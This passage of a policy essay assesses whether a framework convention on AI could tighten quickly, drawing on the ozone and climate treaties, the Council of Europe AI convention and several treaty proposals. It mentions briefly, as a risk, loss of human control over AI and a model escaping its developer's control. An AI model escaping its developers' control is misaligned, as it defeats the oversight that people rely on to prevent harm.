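The model leaves out three things that could change the ranking. The first is that some harms fade. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2009), ozone-depleting gases in the atmosphere peaked in 1992–1994, a few years after the Montreal Protocol took effect, and have since declined. If 4% of the accumulated harm in the model disappeared each year, the total would stay at or below 25 even under a treaty that never cut anything. Slow tightening is much safer for such a harm than for carbon dioxide, a good part of which stays in the air for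 centuries.

The model also assumes that everyone knows where the threshold is. Suppose instead that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 15 and 45. Then the weak treaty that tightens has a 27% chance of crossing it and the strong treaty that starts later has a 22% chance, although both looked safe when the threshold was known. This uncertainty is a reason to value every unit avoided, and it makes small differences between designs matter more than they first appear to.

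Learning is the hardest omission to quantify. According to Gehring, a panel during the early Montreal talks brought together industries that used ozone-depleting chemicals and companies that made substitutes, to establish which uses already had a marketable replacement. Governments could then no longer credibly oppose controls on those uses by saying that no alternative existed.

The model treats a weak start and a strong treaty as alternatives, but a weak start may affect when the strong treaty arrives. If research under a weak convention brought the strong treaty forward from year 12 to year 8, total harm would be at most 17.5. If the convention gave governments an excuse to put the treaty off until year 21, and achieved nothing itself, the total would be 30.5. The transformationalists expect something like the first outcome and the critics something like the second.

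### Adjustment by majority

The ozone parties' adjustment procedure is still the best way to shorten a round of tightening. It was faster than an amendment at London in 1990 and again at Copenhagen in 1992. The Copenhagen adjustments took effect in 1993 (UNEP Ozone Secretariat), and the Copenhagen amendment on 14 June 1994 (Ecolex, *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*). A later adjustment, adopted in Quito on 9 November 2018, was in force for Canada by 21 June 2019 (Government of Canada, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 2023). Harm that doubles every year would grow by about half in those seven months, but to 32 times its original level over a five-year round.

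Amendments also leave states with different obligations. Gehring counted 188 members of the protocol in November 2004, of which 175 were bound by the 1990 amendment but only 84 by the 1999 amendment. In 1990 the parties had reduced this kind of delay by requiring only 20 ratifications for entry into force, instead of the 38 required under the usual rule.

Gehring argues that governments accepted majority adjustment because the chemicals were well known and negotiators already expected to phase them out, so giving up the veto carried little risk. That is less encouraging for treaties whose governments still disagree about whether to act, since they have much more to lose by giving it up. Even the ozone parties needed an amendment to add hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of the older chemicals and warm the climate. The parties are still phasing HFCs down, according to the Earth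 Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

Under other treaties, amendments to an annex take effect automatically, often after 90 days, for every party that does not object. The parties to the London Convention on dumping at sea used this procedure to restrict and later ban burning waste at sea. Under the whaling convention, one state's objection gives the others more time to object as well, so no state has to accept a limit its competitors have refused. But Gehring found that treaties after the early 1970s mostly reserved the procedure for technical details. Governments had seen how much an annex could change, so they moved the important obligations into protocols, which they could decline to ratify.

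### Provisional application

Governments can also agree to apply a treaty before it enters into force. GATT members, for example, applied the agreement provisionally from 1948 until the WTO replaced it in 1995, and negotiated decades of tariff cuts under it. A government can normally stop provisional application by giving notice that it does not intend to join, so the arrangement works best when each state loses something by leaving. A country that left the GATT would have lost the lower tariffs on its exports, while a government that abandons an emissions limit loses much less.

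Interim decisions are a looser version of the same idea. In 1990 the Montreal parties set up a temporary fund for developing countries by a simple decision, although the protocol did not expressly give them that power. The fund began work in 1991, with $160–240 million for three years, before the amendment that made it permanent took effect. The climate parties agreed on the rules for Kyoto's project credits in 2001, more than three years before the protocol entered into force.

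When governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol under the Convention on Biological Diversity, they also recognised a need for interim arrangements, but the purpose of these was to prepare for the protocol's operation. Governments can start a fund, a committee or a set of rules early in this way. Limits that cost a reluctant government money are harder to start early, because its parliament may insist on approving them first.

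### Automatic triggers

A trigger changes a treaty's rules on a set date or after a measurable event, without another negotiation. Ecolex's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* describes several. The ban on importing the listed chemicals from non-members began one year after the protocol took effect, and developing-country members could not export them to non-members after January 1993. The consumption limit on developing countries' ten-year delay was also a trigger.

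Governments outside the protocol could therefore see in advance when they would lose part of their market. It is hard to tell how many joined for that reason, because the fund for developing countries attracted members too.

Susskind's contingent agreements would go further by tying stricter limits to measured harm. None of the six later agreements in the table of delays does this, although it would be especially useful when harm can grow faster than governments negotiate. A government that doubts the warnings might also accept this more readily than an immediate limit, because it would expect the stricter limits never to apply. The parties would still have to agree on who measures the harm, and a government facing an expensive cut would have a strong reason to dispute the result or leave the agreement.

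### Deadlines for protocols

Treaty negotiators have often reached agreement when they had a deadline. More than 140 states negotiated the climate convention in less than 17 months, by the United Nations' account, because they wanted it ready for the Earth Summit in June 1992. Negotiators also met their deadlines for the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement.

But governments can meet a deadline by agreeing to weaker terms. In 1992 they left a binding limit on emissions out of the climate convention, and in 2015 they let each state choose its own limit. When the parties would not compromise on the main issue, they missed the deadline, as at Copenhagen in 2009 and with the Pandemic Agreement's annex in May 2026. A deadline in a convention would be more useful with a default, such as a modest cut that applies automatically if the parties fail to agree on a protocol. Reluctant states would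 then gain less by delaying, though they would have to accept the default when they joined.

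## Proposals for a framework convention on AI and the agreements that exist

Two 2024 proposals for a framework convention on AI would use deadlines, triggers and early duties to bring in strict rules sooner. One comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the other from Villalobos and Maas of the Institute for Law & AI. Governments have not taken up either. The only framework convention on AI that governments have written is the Council of Europe's, which is about human rights and is not yet in force.

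### A convention with a safety protocol

The CIGI proposal, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), calls for governments to quickly adopt a short convention, together with at least one protocol. The convention would aim to share the benefits of AI, reduce its global risks, and let the world make the decisions about its future that a small number of people in a few companies now make. It would set up a COP but leave other institutions to the protocols, because those institutions would take time to negotiate.

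Cass-Beggs and colleagues list nine possible protocols. Three would cover access to AI, its use for global public goods such as vaccines, and the sharing of income from it. Four would deal with public safety, concentration of power, manipulation and military use. The other two would set up a process for making decisions that affect everyone, and a worldwide discussion of AI that matches human abilities or might be sentient. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want the promises to share income to be made early, since they are easier to get before the gains arrive.

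The safety protocol would come first, because the harm it addresses could be catastrophic and might be possible within a few years. It would cover the use of AI as a weapon and the loss of human control over AI. Each state would have to keep unacceptably dangerous AI out of the territory it controls, enforce common standards and let others monitor its AI facilities. Restrictions on a system would depend on how much risk it poses to the whole world.

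| Assessed risk | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common restrictions |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets common standards, such as outside safety tests and protection against theft |
| Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until safety methods improve |

The joint laboratory is meant to stop companies and countries from cutting corners to beat each other. The proposal also includes a council to set the thresholds and decide on sanctions, a scientific commission to assess the risks, an agency to write standards and monitor compliance, and an adjudicator to settle disputes.

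The tiers would work much like an automatic trigger. If the commission found a type of model more dangerous than it had thought, stricter rules would apply without a new treaty. The rules could also loosen as safety methods improved. Where scientists disagree, Cass-Beggs and colleagues would have regulators use the most cautious reasonable estimate.

They mention nuclear power plants as one guide to an acceptable level of risk. The chance of severe core damage at a plant typically has to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. A similar limit for AI would have to take account of the number of AI systems. If 50 systems each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be about 5%.

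Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that methods for measuring these risks are at an early stage and that states will need incentives to join. They do not say how the council would vote. If it needed consensus, a single government could keep a dangerous type of model in a lenient tier.

### Strict duties in the convention itself

Villalobos and Maas worry that AI law will split into rival blocs. The United States and its allies might write one treaty on model safety, with terms loose enough to preserve their lead. China might organise another with countries that felt excluded, and emphasise shared benefits and strict limits on risk. A framework convention could keep both groups in one system by starting with duties that interest each.

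They also see the "Collingridge dilemma" as a reason to postpone some of the detail. A new technology is easiest to control before anyone understands its effects, and by the time people do, it is hard to change. But the risks of AI may be more immediate than those of climate change, or harder to repair, so Villalobos and Maas doubt that a convention with only vague duties would be enough. Their hybrid design would change the usual model in four ways.

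- **Prohibitions from the start.** Where states already agree, the convention would contain specific duties. It might ban highly advanced systems that can plan over long periods, that may pursue goals their developers did not intend, or that many people could easily misuse.
- **Early verification.** A new or existing institution would check compliance immediately. If governments would not accept a detailed system, the convention would create a basic one that the COP could develop without a protocol.
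- **A list of protocols.** The parties would have to negotiate the protocols on the list, perhaps by set dates, and could add others later.
- **Economic incentives.** States might have to meet the treaty's standards to sell in other members' markets or to share in certain benefits of AI. The nuclear non-proliferation regime similarly links access to civilian nuclear technology to its members' duties.

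The case for immediate prohibitions depends on how much governments agree. Villalobos and Maas cite two UN resolutions from 2024 that call for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and a growing view among governments and experts that some uses should be banned. Governments can support that wording and still disagree about which systems fit the description.

The two proposals would treat a reluctant state differently. Under the CIGI design, it could join the convention and stay out of the safety protocol, as the United States did with the Kyoto Protocol. Cass-Beggs and colleagues accept that a core group might adopt the protocol first, but say it must eventually apply everywhere. Under the hybrid design, a state that refused the prohibitions would have to stay out of the convention. A state that accepted them could still join and refuse the later protocols, as Villalobos and Maas admit. They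 also warn that a weak convention might give the illusion of comprehensive regulation and crowd out better rules.

Two proposals from 2025 skip the framework stage. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, signed by more than 200 prominent people, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training from the start. They want to prevent anyone from building AI far more capable than humans before it is safe to do so, which leaves little room for a weak first treaty.

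### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, and is separate from the European Union. The EU and eleven non-member countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan, helped negotiate its AI convention. China did not take part. The Council opened the treaty for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024).

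The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party has to take measures to protect human dignity, equality and privacy, make AI systems transparent, and hold someone responsible for the harm these systems cause. People whose rights an AI system has violated must have a way to complain and enough information to contest decisions made using the system. Governments also have to assess risks and consider whether any uses need a moratorium or a ban.

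Most of these duties require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government may be able to meet them with laws it already has. The Council of Europe (2024) states in its explanatory report that the treaty is intended to apply existing human rights obligations to AI, not to create new ones. Villalobos and Maas therefore consider most of the treaty redundant.

Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, is more favourable. She argues that abstract duties are not necessarily weak, and that the treaty's principles could help courts work out what human rights law requires of AI, which is still unclear. But she also found that the negotiators had weakened the treaty's protections. The first draft, in June 2022, gave people a right to human review and a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system. By July 2023 the negotiators had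 removed most such rights. The final text only requires each party to "seek to ensure", as appropriate, that people are told when they are interacting with AI.

### Security, research and private companies

The convention excludes national defence completely. Parties also do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security, though those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. The convention covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake.

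Another exemption covers research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty would therefore largely not apply to a company training a dangerous model in its own laboratory. Once the company released the model, the treaty would in principle apply to its design and development too.

The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, had asked for stricter terms. It wanted security and defence activities to be exempt only if they complied with human rights law. It also wanted limits or bans on uses of AI that violate human rights, and a provision on health and the environment. The final text applies the human rights condition to national security but not to defence. It requires governments to consider bans but not to impose any, and it has no specific provision on health and the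 environment.

Private companies were the most contentious subject. The early drafts applied to both public and private bodies. Under the final text, the full duties cover public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each government has to "address" the risks and declare how it will do so. The government can apply the treaty's principles to these companies or take "other appropriate measures", which the explanatory report says may include voluntary ones.

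Norway chose to apply the principles to companies, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply them through its AI Act, which it had already passed, so ratification adds little to what companies there must do. The drafters expected governments that chose other measures to develop their approach over time, a version of the argument that weak commitments tighten. But they are not required to, and a party can change its declaration in either direction at any time.

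### One ratification in two years

The Council of Europe's AI treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council members. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories but only one ratification as of 23 October 2026. Albania was the latest to sign, in June (Council of Europe, 2026).

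Only the EU has ratified the convention. The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that members approved it on 11 March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU completed ratification on 15 May at a meeting in Chișinău, according to the Council of Europe (2026). This counts towards the five ratifications needed for the convention to enter into force, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately. Unless other Council of Europe members join, the three will have to come from 15 signatories that include the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

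The AI convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts when the last necessary ratification arrives. If that ratification arrived in mid-December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027. By early December 2026 it had been open for signature for 27 months, longer than the tobacco convention took to enter into force, and it still needed four of the five required ratifications.

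### A framework in form

The AI convention has the features that Matz-Lück identified in framework conventions: an objective, broad duties and institutions. Its preamble refers to its "framework character" and allows for further instruments on specific issues. The COP can consider additions and amendments, and each party must report within two years of joining and periodically after that.

But in the drafting process "framework" mainly meant that the convention would set out broad principles. Stoyanova traces the choice to a 2020 feasibility study, which contrasted this form with an ordinary convention of concrete duties and rights. The study gave three advantages of the looser form: detailed rules might be premature, more states would join, and rigid regulation might obstruct innovation. These are reasons for giving governments discretion, and they do not require a follow-up agreement.

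The convention provides correspondingly little for a second step. It lists no protocols and sets no date for negotiating one. The COP meets when necessary or when a majority of the parties ask, not every year. An amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it, so one government can block it for all the others. The climate convention requires acceptance by only three-fourths of its parties.

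Adding members is also hard. After the treaty enters into force, a country that did not help negotiate it can join only if all the parties agree to invite it, so a single party could keep China out. Any party can leave on about three months' notice, compared with a year for the Paris Agreement. The parties could still add a protocol, as the Council of Europe has often done with its other treaties, but they would have to start the process themselves.

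### Summits, the UN and voluntary commitments

All the other main international arrangements on AI are political or voluntary. The table runs roughly from the least formal to the most.

| Arrangement | Who has committed | To what | Provision for tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue, 2026 | Two governments | Talks and a channel for AI incidents | Further talks |
| White House accord, 2026 | AI companies, voluntarily | Safety teams and outside auditors | Minimum standards due in January 2027 |
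| Summit declarations, since 2023 | Governments that endorse each text | General aims and joint research | Another summit, with a new text |
| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | UN members, through a resolution | Scientific reports and regular meetings | New evidence, but no mandate to write rules |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Nobody bound until it enters into force | Human rights duties | Amendments that every party accepts |

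The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU recognised the risks of the most advanced AI and commissioned a scientific report. At Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risks and to link their national AI safety institutes. The Paris summit in February 2025 turned to wider economic and social questions. Its declaration set no thresholds for severe risks, and the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it. India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

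These meetings look like climate COPs but have no treaty behind them and no agenda that carries unfinished items forward. Each host chooses the themes of its own summit, so the thresholds promised at Seoul could go undiscussed at later ones. In 2024, Cass-Beggs and colleagues recommended that the summits and the UN talks adopt the measures in their proposal, which would have created a treaty and a COP.

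The UN now has the more permanent institutions. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel can inform policy but not prescribe it, and both bodies deal only with civilian uses. Like the UN's climate science panel, the AI panel began without a treaty, but the 2025 resolution does not open negotiations on one.

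The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with companies on 29 September 2026, has the nearest deadlines. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is his administration's term for all AI. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Villalobos and Maas wanted protocols to include dated steps like these, but the accord is voluntary and places no duties on other governments.

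The United States and China agreed in the same month to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that this promise did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Without an agreed text, neither government can easily hold the other to the promise, and later negotiators have no wording to tighten.

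## Whether the design fits AI

American and Chinese leaders accept general statements about AI more readily than written commitments. Governments in that situation have often chosen a framework convention. Whether one on AI would tighten in time depends on the same four premises as it does for climate change: vague terms must bring in the states that matter, membership must change what those states want, the treaty's institutions must turn that change into stricter rules, and the rules must arrive before the harm is irreversible.

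### Which states would join

Many governments are interested in international rules on AI. In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that states should consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. Turkey's president also asked for a common legal framework, according to *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026). The same month, leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards for frontier AI (the most capable models), enable verification and convene states when models pass certain capability thresholds.

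The signatories include Germany, Canada, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, but The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) notes that the United States and China are missing. Nearly every new member of the climate convention brought some emissions under the treaty, but an AI convention could have a hundred members and still cover hardly any frontier development.

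The other countries still matter because the Netherlands, which signed the call, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and because development could move to states outside a treaty. Smaller states also have a reason to join early, since Villalobos and Maas note that a framework convention assures its members a place in later negotiations. Without one, powerful states can choose their partners issue by issue.

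Vague duties probably attract most states, but it is doubtful that they would attract the United States, which has the most frontier AI companies. They might attract China, which endorsed the Bletchley declaration in 2023. The United States endorsed it too, but then refused to sign even the Paris summit's non-binding declaration, and it is leaving the climate convention. Weak terms do little to attract a government that objects to the institution itself. The Council of Europe's convention also leaves governments wide discretion, but only the EU has ratified it.

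### What governments would tell each other

The strongest argument for learning is that governments misjudge their own interests. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If so, a shared scientific body could help by persuading each government that the danger is real and that the other sees it too.

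However, evidence about AI can make governments less willing to tighten a treaty. When European governments learned that acid rain was killing their own forests, they had a reason to cut emissions. A report that a new model can break into well-defended networks gives a government reason to fear the technology, but also to want it first. Balakrishnan said that China missed the industrial revolution, suffered for it and does not intend to miss this one.

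Rivals also have more to hide in AI, because a detailed account of how a company trains its models could help competitors catch up, while a country's emissions inventory gives them little they can use. In November 2026 METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the study as heavily redacted. According to METR, Anthropic removed the bulk of the most informative evidence because it could speed up other developers. Governments would probably be at least as guarded with a foreign rival.

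Warnings about accidents are easier to share, because they reveal less and everyone benefits from hearing that a safeguard has failed. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and large AI companies pledged on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents.

A treaty might also change governments from within by giving officials a permanent job. The Asia Society Center for China Analysis' *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither the United States nor China has a mature system for governing frontier AI as a matter of national security. Compulsory reports would require each government to put someone in charge. This seems more realistic than hoping a scientific panel will end the rivalry.

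### Who could block stricter rules

Under consensus, any party could block a protocol. But the United States and China would each have a veto in practice under any voting rule, since either could refuse to ratify. An entry threshold like Kyoto's could make that veto formal. If a protocol took effect only after states with 55% of the world's AI computing power had ratified it, a state with more than 45% could stop it alone, and a state with less could demand concessions, as Russia did.

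Countries without frontier AI companies could also delay a protocol until they got a share of the benefits, much as developing countries have insisted on access to vaccines in the pandemic talks.

The concentration of AI development also helps, because two governments and a few companies could settle most of the matter. CFC production was concentrated too, and the American producers came to support international controls once they expected to sell substitutes. AI companies have no obvious substitute for a more capable model. They might accept licensing, whose costs would be harder for smaller competitors to bear, but a limit on training would stop them from building their next product.

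### Seventeen doublings between reviews

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks.

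Over a five-year review cycle like the Paris Agreement's, task length would double almost 17 times, growing by a factor of about 100,000. From 27 hours, it would reach about 1,400 working years. No one could use a task that long as a test, so the trend can't be taken literally that far. The table shows how much anything that doubles at a steady rate grows between rounds. Seven months is about how long one adjustment under the Montreal Protocol took to enter into force.

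| Doubling time | Growth in 7 months | Growth in 1 year | Growth in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 3.8 times | 10 times | 100,000 times |
| 1 year | 1.5 times | 2 times | 32 times |
| 3 years | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 3.2 times |

If the danger from AI grew at the rate in the top row, even annual meetings would be too slow, and the ozone parties' procedure would barely keep up. But METR measures capability, and harm also depends on who can use a model, what they want to do with it, which safeguards the developer has added and how well others can defend themselves. Harm may also grow unevenly. Ten doublings might do little damage, and the eleventh might let a small group design a dangerous virus.

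Checks on METR's method support the growth rate more than the exact time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in ability.

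METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks with answers that a computer can check. When models designed new AI tests, METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

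A constant 33-fold gap would matter less than it seems, because it equals about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If the horizon for real work doubles only every year or two, governments have more time, though a five-year cycle is still long.

Job losses and dependence on AI advice spread only as fast as people and companies adopt AI, so if adoption is slow, a treaty that tightened over a decade could still affect them. The premise that a treaty has time to tighten is therefore plausible for harms from widespread use. It is weak for sudden catastrophes, because a cyberattack needs only one capable model and one user, and a model that escapes its developer's control may not need a user at all.

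### Three routes to an agreement

Governments could start with a broad framework, a narrow binding agreement among a few states, or national rules and informal coordination. The best choice depends mainly on how fast the danger from AI grows and whether the United States and China will accept limits.

| | Both will accept limits | One or both refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Danger grows over many years | Broad convention with some strict duties from the start | Broad convention with vague duties, reporting and regular meetings |
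| Danger arrives in one or two years | Narrow agreement, opened to others quickly | National rules and informal coordination |

A broad framework is the best choice if governments have ten years or more and still disagree about which rules they need. Villalobos and Maas warn that a detailed treaty could lock in rules for decades, because treaties with many members are hard to amend, and rules written for the models of 2026 might soon be irrelevant. A framework is also attractive if addressing the main harms requires action from nearly every country. It is a poor choice if AI develops quickly, since binding agreements outside the ozone regime have come roughly 10 to 14 years apart.

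The most detailed narrow draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would ban training that uses more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so companies had already passed the proposed limit by 2025. The parties would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. The United States and China would run the executive council at first and could add other powerful states later.

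This draft requires far more verification than any framework convention. Intelligence agencies and police would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is a leading Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.

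Research is harder to monitor than chips, since a better algorithm can be sent by email. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addresses this problem and notes that the choice of inspectors affects both a scheme's political prospects and its security risks. A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, states in its preamble that the treaty's stability depends on verification.

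Other drafts are less demanding. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes strict oversight above a computing threshold, with audits of models, security and company governance. Under this proposal, a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes adding an international agency to monitor national rules and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

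Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are confident that independent auditors could check limits on frontier development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more cautious, warning that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, could make verification much harder. Waiting is therefore risky even if no harm occurs in the meantime, because inspectors may later be unable to verify an agreement that they could verify today.

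A narrow agreement makes most sense if the danger is one or two years away and both governments believe that, but it would still have to expand quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, they estimate that someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They expect the two powers to bring in nearly every other country, using sanctions if necessary, but admit that the political will does not exist yet.

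A club of states can find it difficult to add members later. The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime gained members outside Europe, but Villalobos and Maas report that Brazil stayed out until 2022 and India still had not signed by 2024, partly because neither had helped to negotiate it. But the agreements that Downs and his colleagues called sequential added members quickly after a strict start. Consulting likely later members early would reduce the risk that they stay out, and would have few drawbacks.

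National rules are the best choice if the danger is close and one of the two powers refuses a treaty. A government can order its own companies to test a model or delay its release within weeks, without waiting for other countries to ratify the order. National rules also suit harms that stay mostly within one country. But a government that restrains its companies may fall behind one that does not. Balakrishnan thinks the rivalry between the powers and the money at stake make it too late to call for a halt.

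Informal talks can reduce this weakness and prepare for a treaty. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the US–China dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. This preparation would help on all three routes. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) reached a similar view when they compared a non-proliferation regime, a verification regime and an international monopoly on advanced AI. They thought it was too soon to tell which was most feasible, but found policies that would help under any of them.

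### The proposed remedies

Supporters of a framework convention on AI have ways to make it tighten faster. Past treaties support some of these better than others.

| Remedy | Closest precedent | What the precedent lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled protocols | The climate convention's dated review, which led to Kyoto | A duty to conclude listed protocols by set dates |
| Majority adjustment of limits | Montreal Protocol | A case in which the majority overruled a major power |
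| Automatic triggers | Montreal's trade dates and consumption limit | Limits that tighten when measured danger rises |
| Early verification | Acid rain monitoring; nuclear safeguards | Inspection of how computer chips are used |
| Market access | Montreal's trade ban; access to civilian nuclear technology | Use against the two largest suppliers |

Scheduling protocols in advance would reduce delay more than disagreement. The climate parties adopted Kyoto within three years of a scheduled review, but ratification took seven more, and the pandemic negotiators missed their deadline. A schedule for AI protocols would also need a low ratification threshold, and probably a default rule that applies if the talks fail.

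**Majority adjustment** has the best record for speed. An AI treaty could use it to lower the computing thresholds above which companies must report or stop. The ozone parties gave up their veto over limits on known chemicals that they already expected to phase out, whereas lowering the threshold for stopping could force an American or Chinese company to cancel its most valuable project. Neither government is likely to let other countries outvote it on that, but both might accept majority adjustment of reporting thresholds, where losing a vote would do them much less harm.

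Automatic triggers suit fast AI progress better, because governments agree on the response before they know whom it will hurt. A simple example is a computing threshold that falls on a schedule. If better algorithms made training three times as efficient each year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year to hold the capability of permitted models steady. Governments could write that reduction into the treaty from the start.

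A trigger tied to dangerous capabilities would be more precise, but it has no real precedent and would need a test that everyone trusts. METR says in the title of its update that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Finland and its partners have called only for states to meet when AI crosses a threshold. This trigger is modest, but governments could agree on it now.

**Early verification** has good precedents. The acid rain parties measured pollution crossing borders before they agreed on limits, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty required its non-nuclear members to accept inspections from the start. AI inspections would be more intrusive than pollution monitoring, since inspectors in a data centre might learn military or commercial secrets. But this remedy is the most valuable of the five, because the others depend on knowing what each party is doing. Verification also takes years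 to develop, which is a reason to begin before the parties agree on limits.

**Market access** would work best as leverage over states that need foreign chips or customers. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so members could refuse to supply countries outside the treaty, much as the Montreal Protocol's parties refused to trade CFCs with non-parties. This leverage would be much weaker against the United States and China, which have the largest AI industries and home markets. It also can't stop people from downloading models that are already published. It could therefore help a narrow agreement gain members, but could hardly bring one about in the first place.

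### A weak treaty and the next crisis

The most serious political objection is that a weak treaty would relieve the pressure for a strong one. Public concern about AI rises after accidents, and ministers could respond by signing a convention that commits them to "safe" AI and a yearly meeting. The UN Forum on Forests shows that governments can keep such an arrangement going for decades.

The usual reply is that institutions built early are ready when a crisis changes what governments will accept. The ozone case supports this, because governments had already agreed to continue negotiating on CFCs when scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. The Covid-19 case is less encouraging, because the WHO already had a secretariat, scientific advisers and the power to make treaties, yet its members are still negotiating how to share pathogens and vaccines nearly seven years after the outbreak.

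An early AI treaty would therefore need something governments could use within days of a crisis, such as trained inspectors, an agreed list of the largest data centres and the right to call an emergency meeting. A convention that provided only for general reports and an annual conference would offer little of this, and would be the kind of treaty most likely to reassure the public without reducing the danger.
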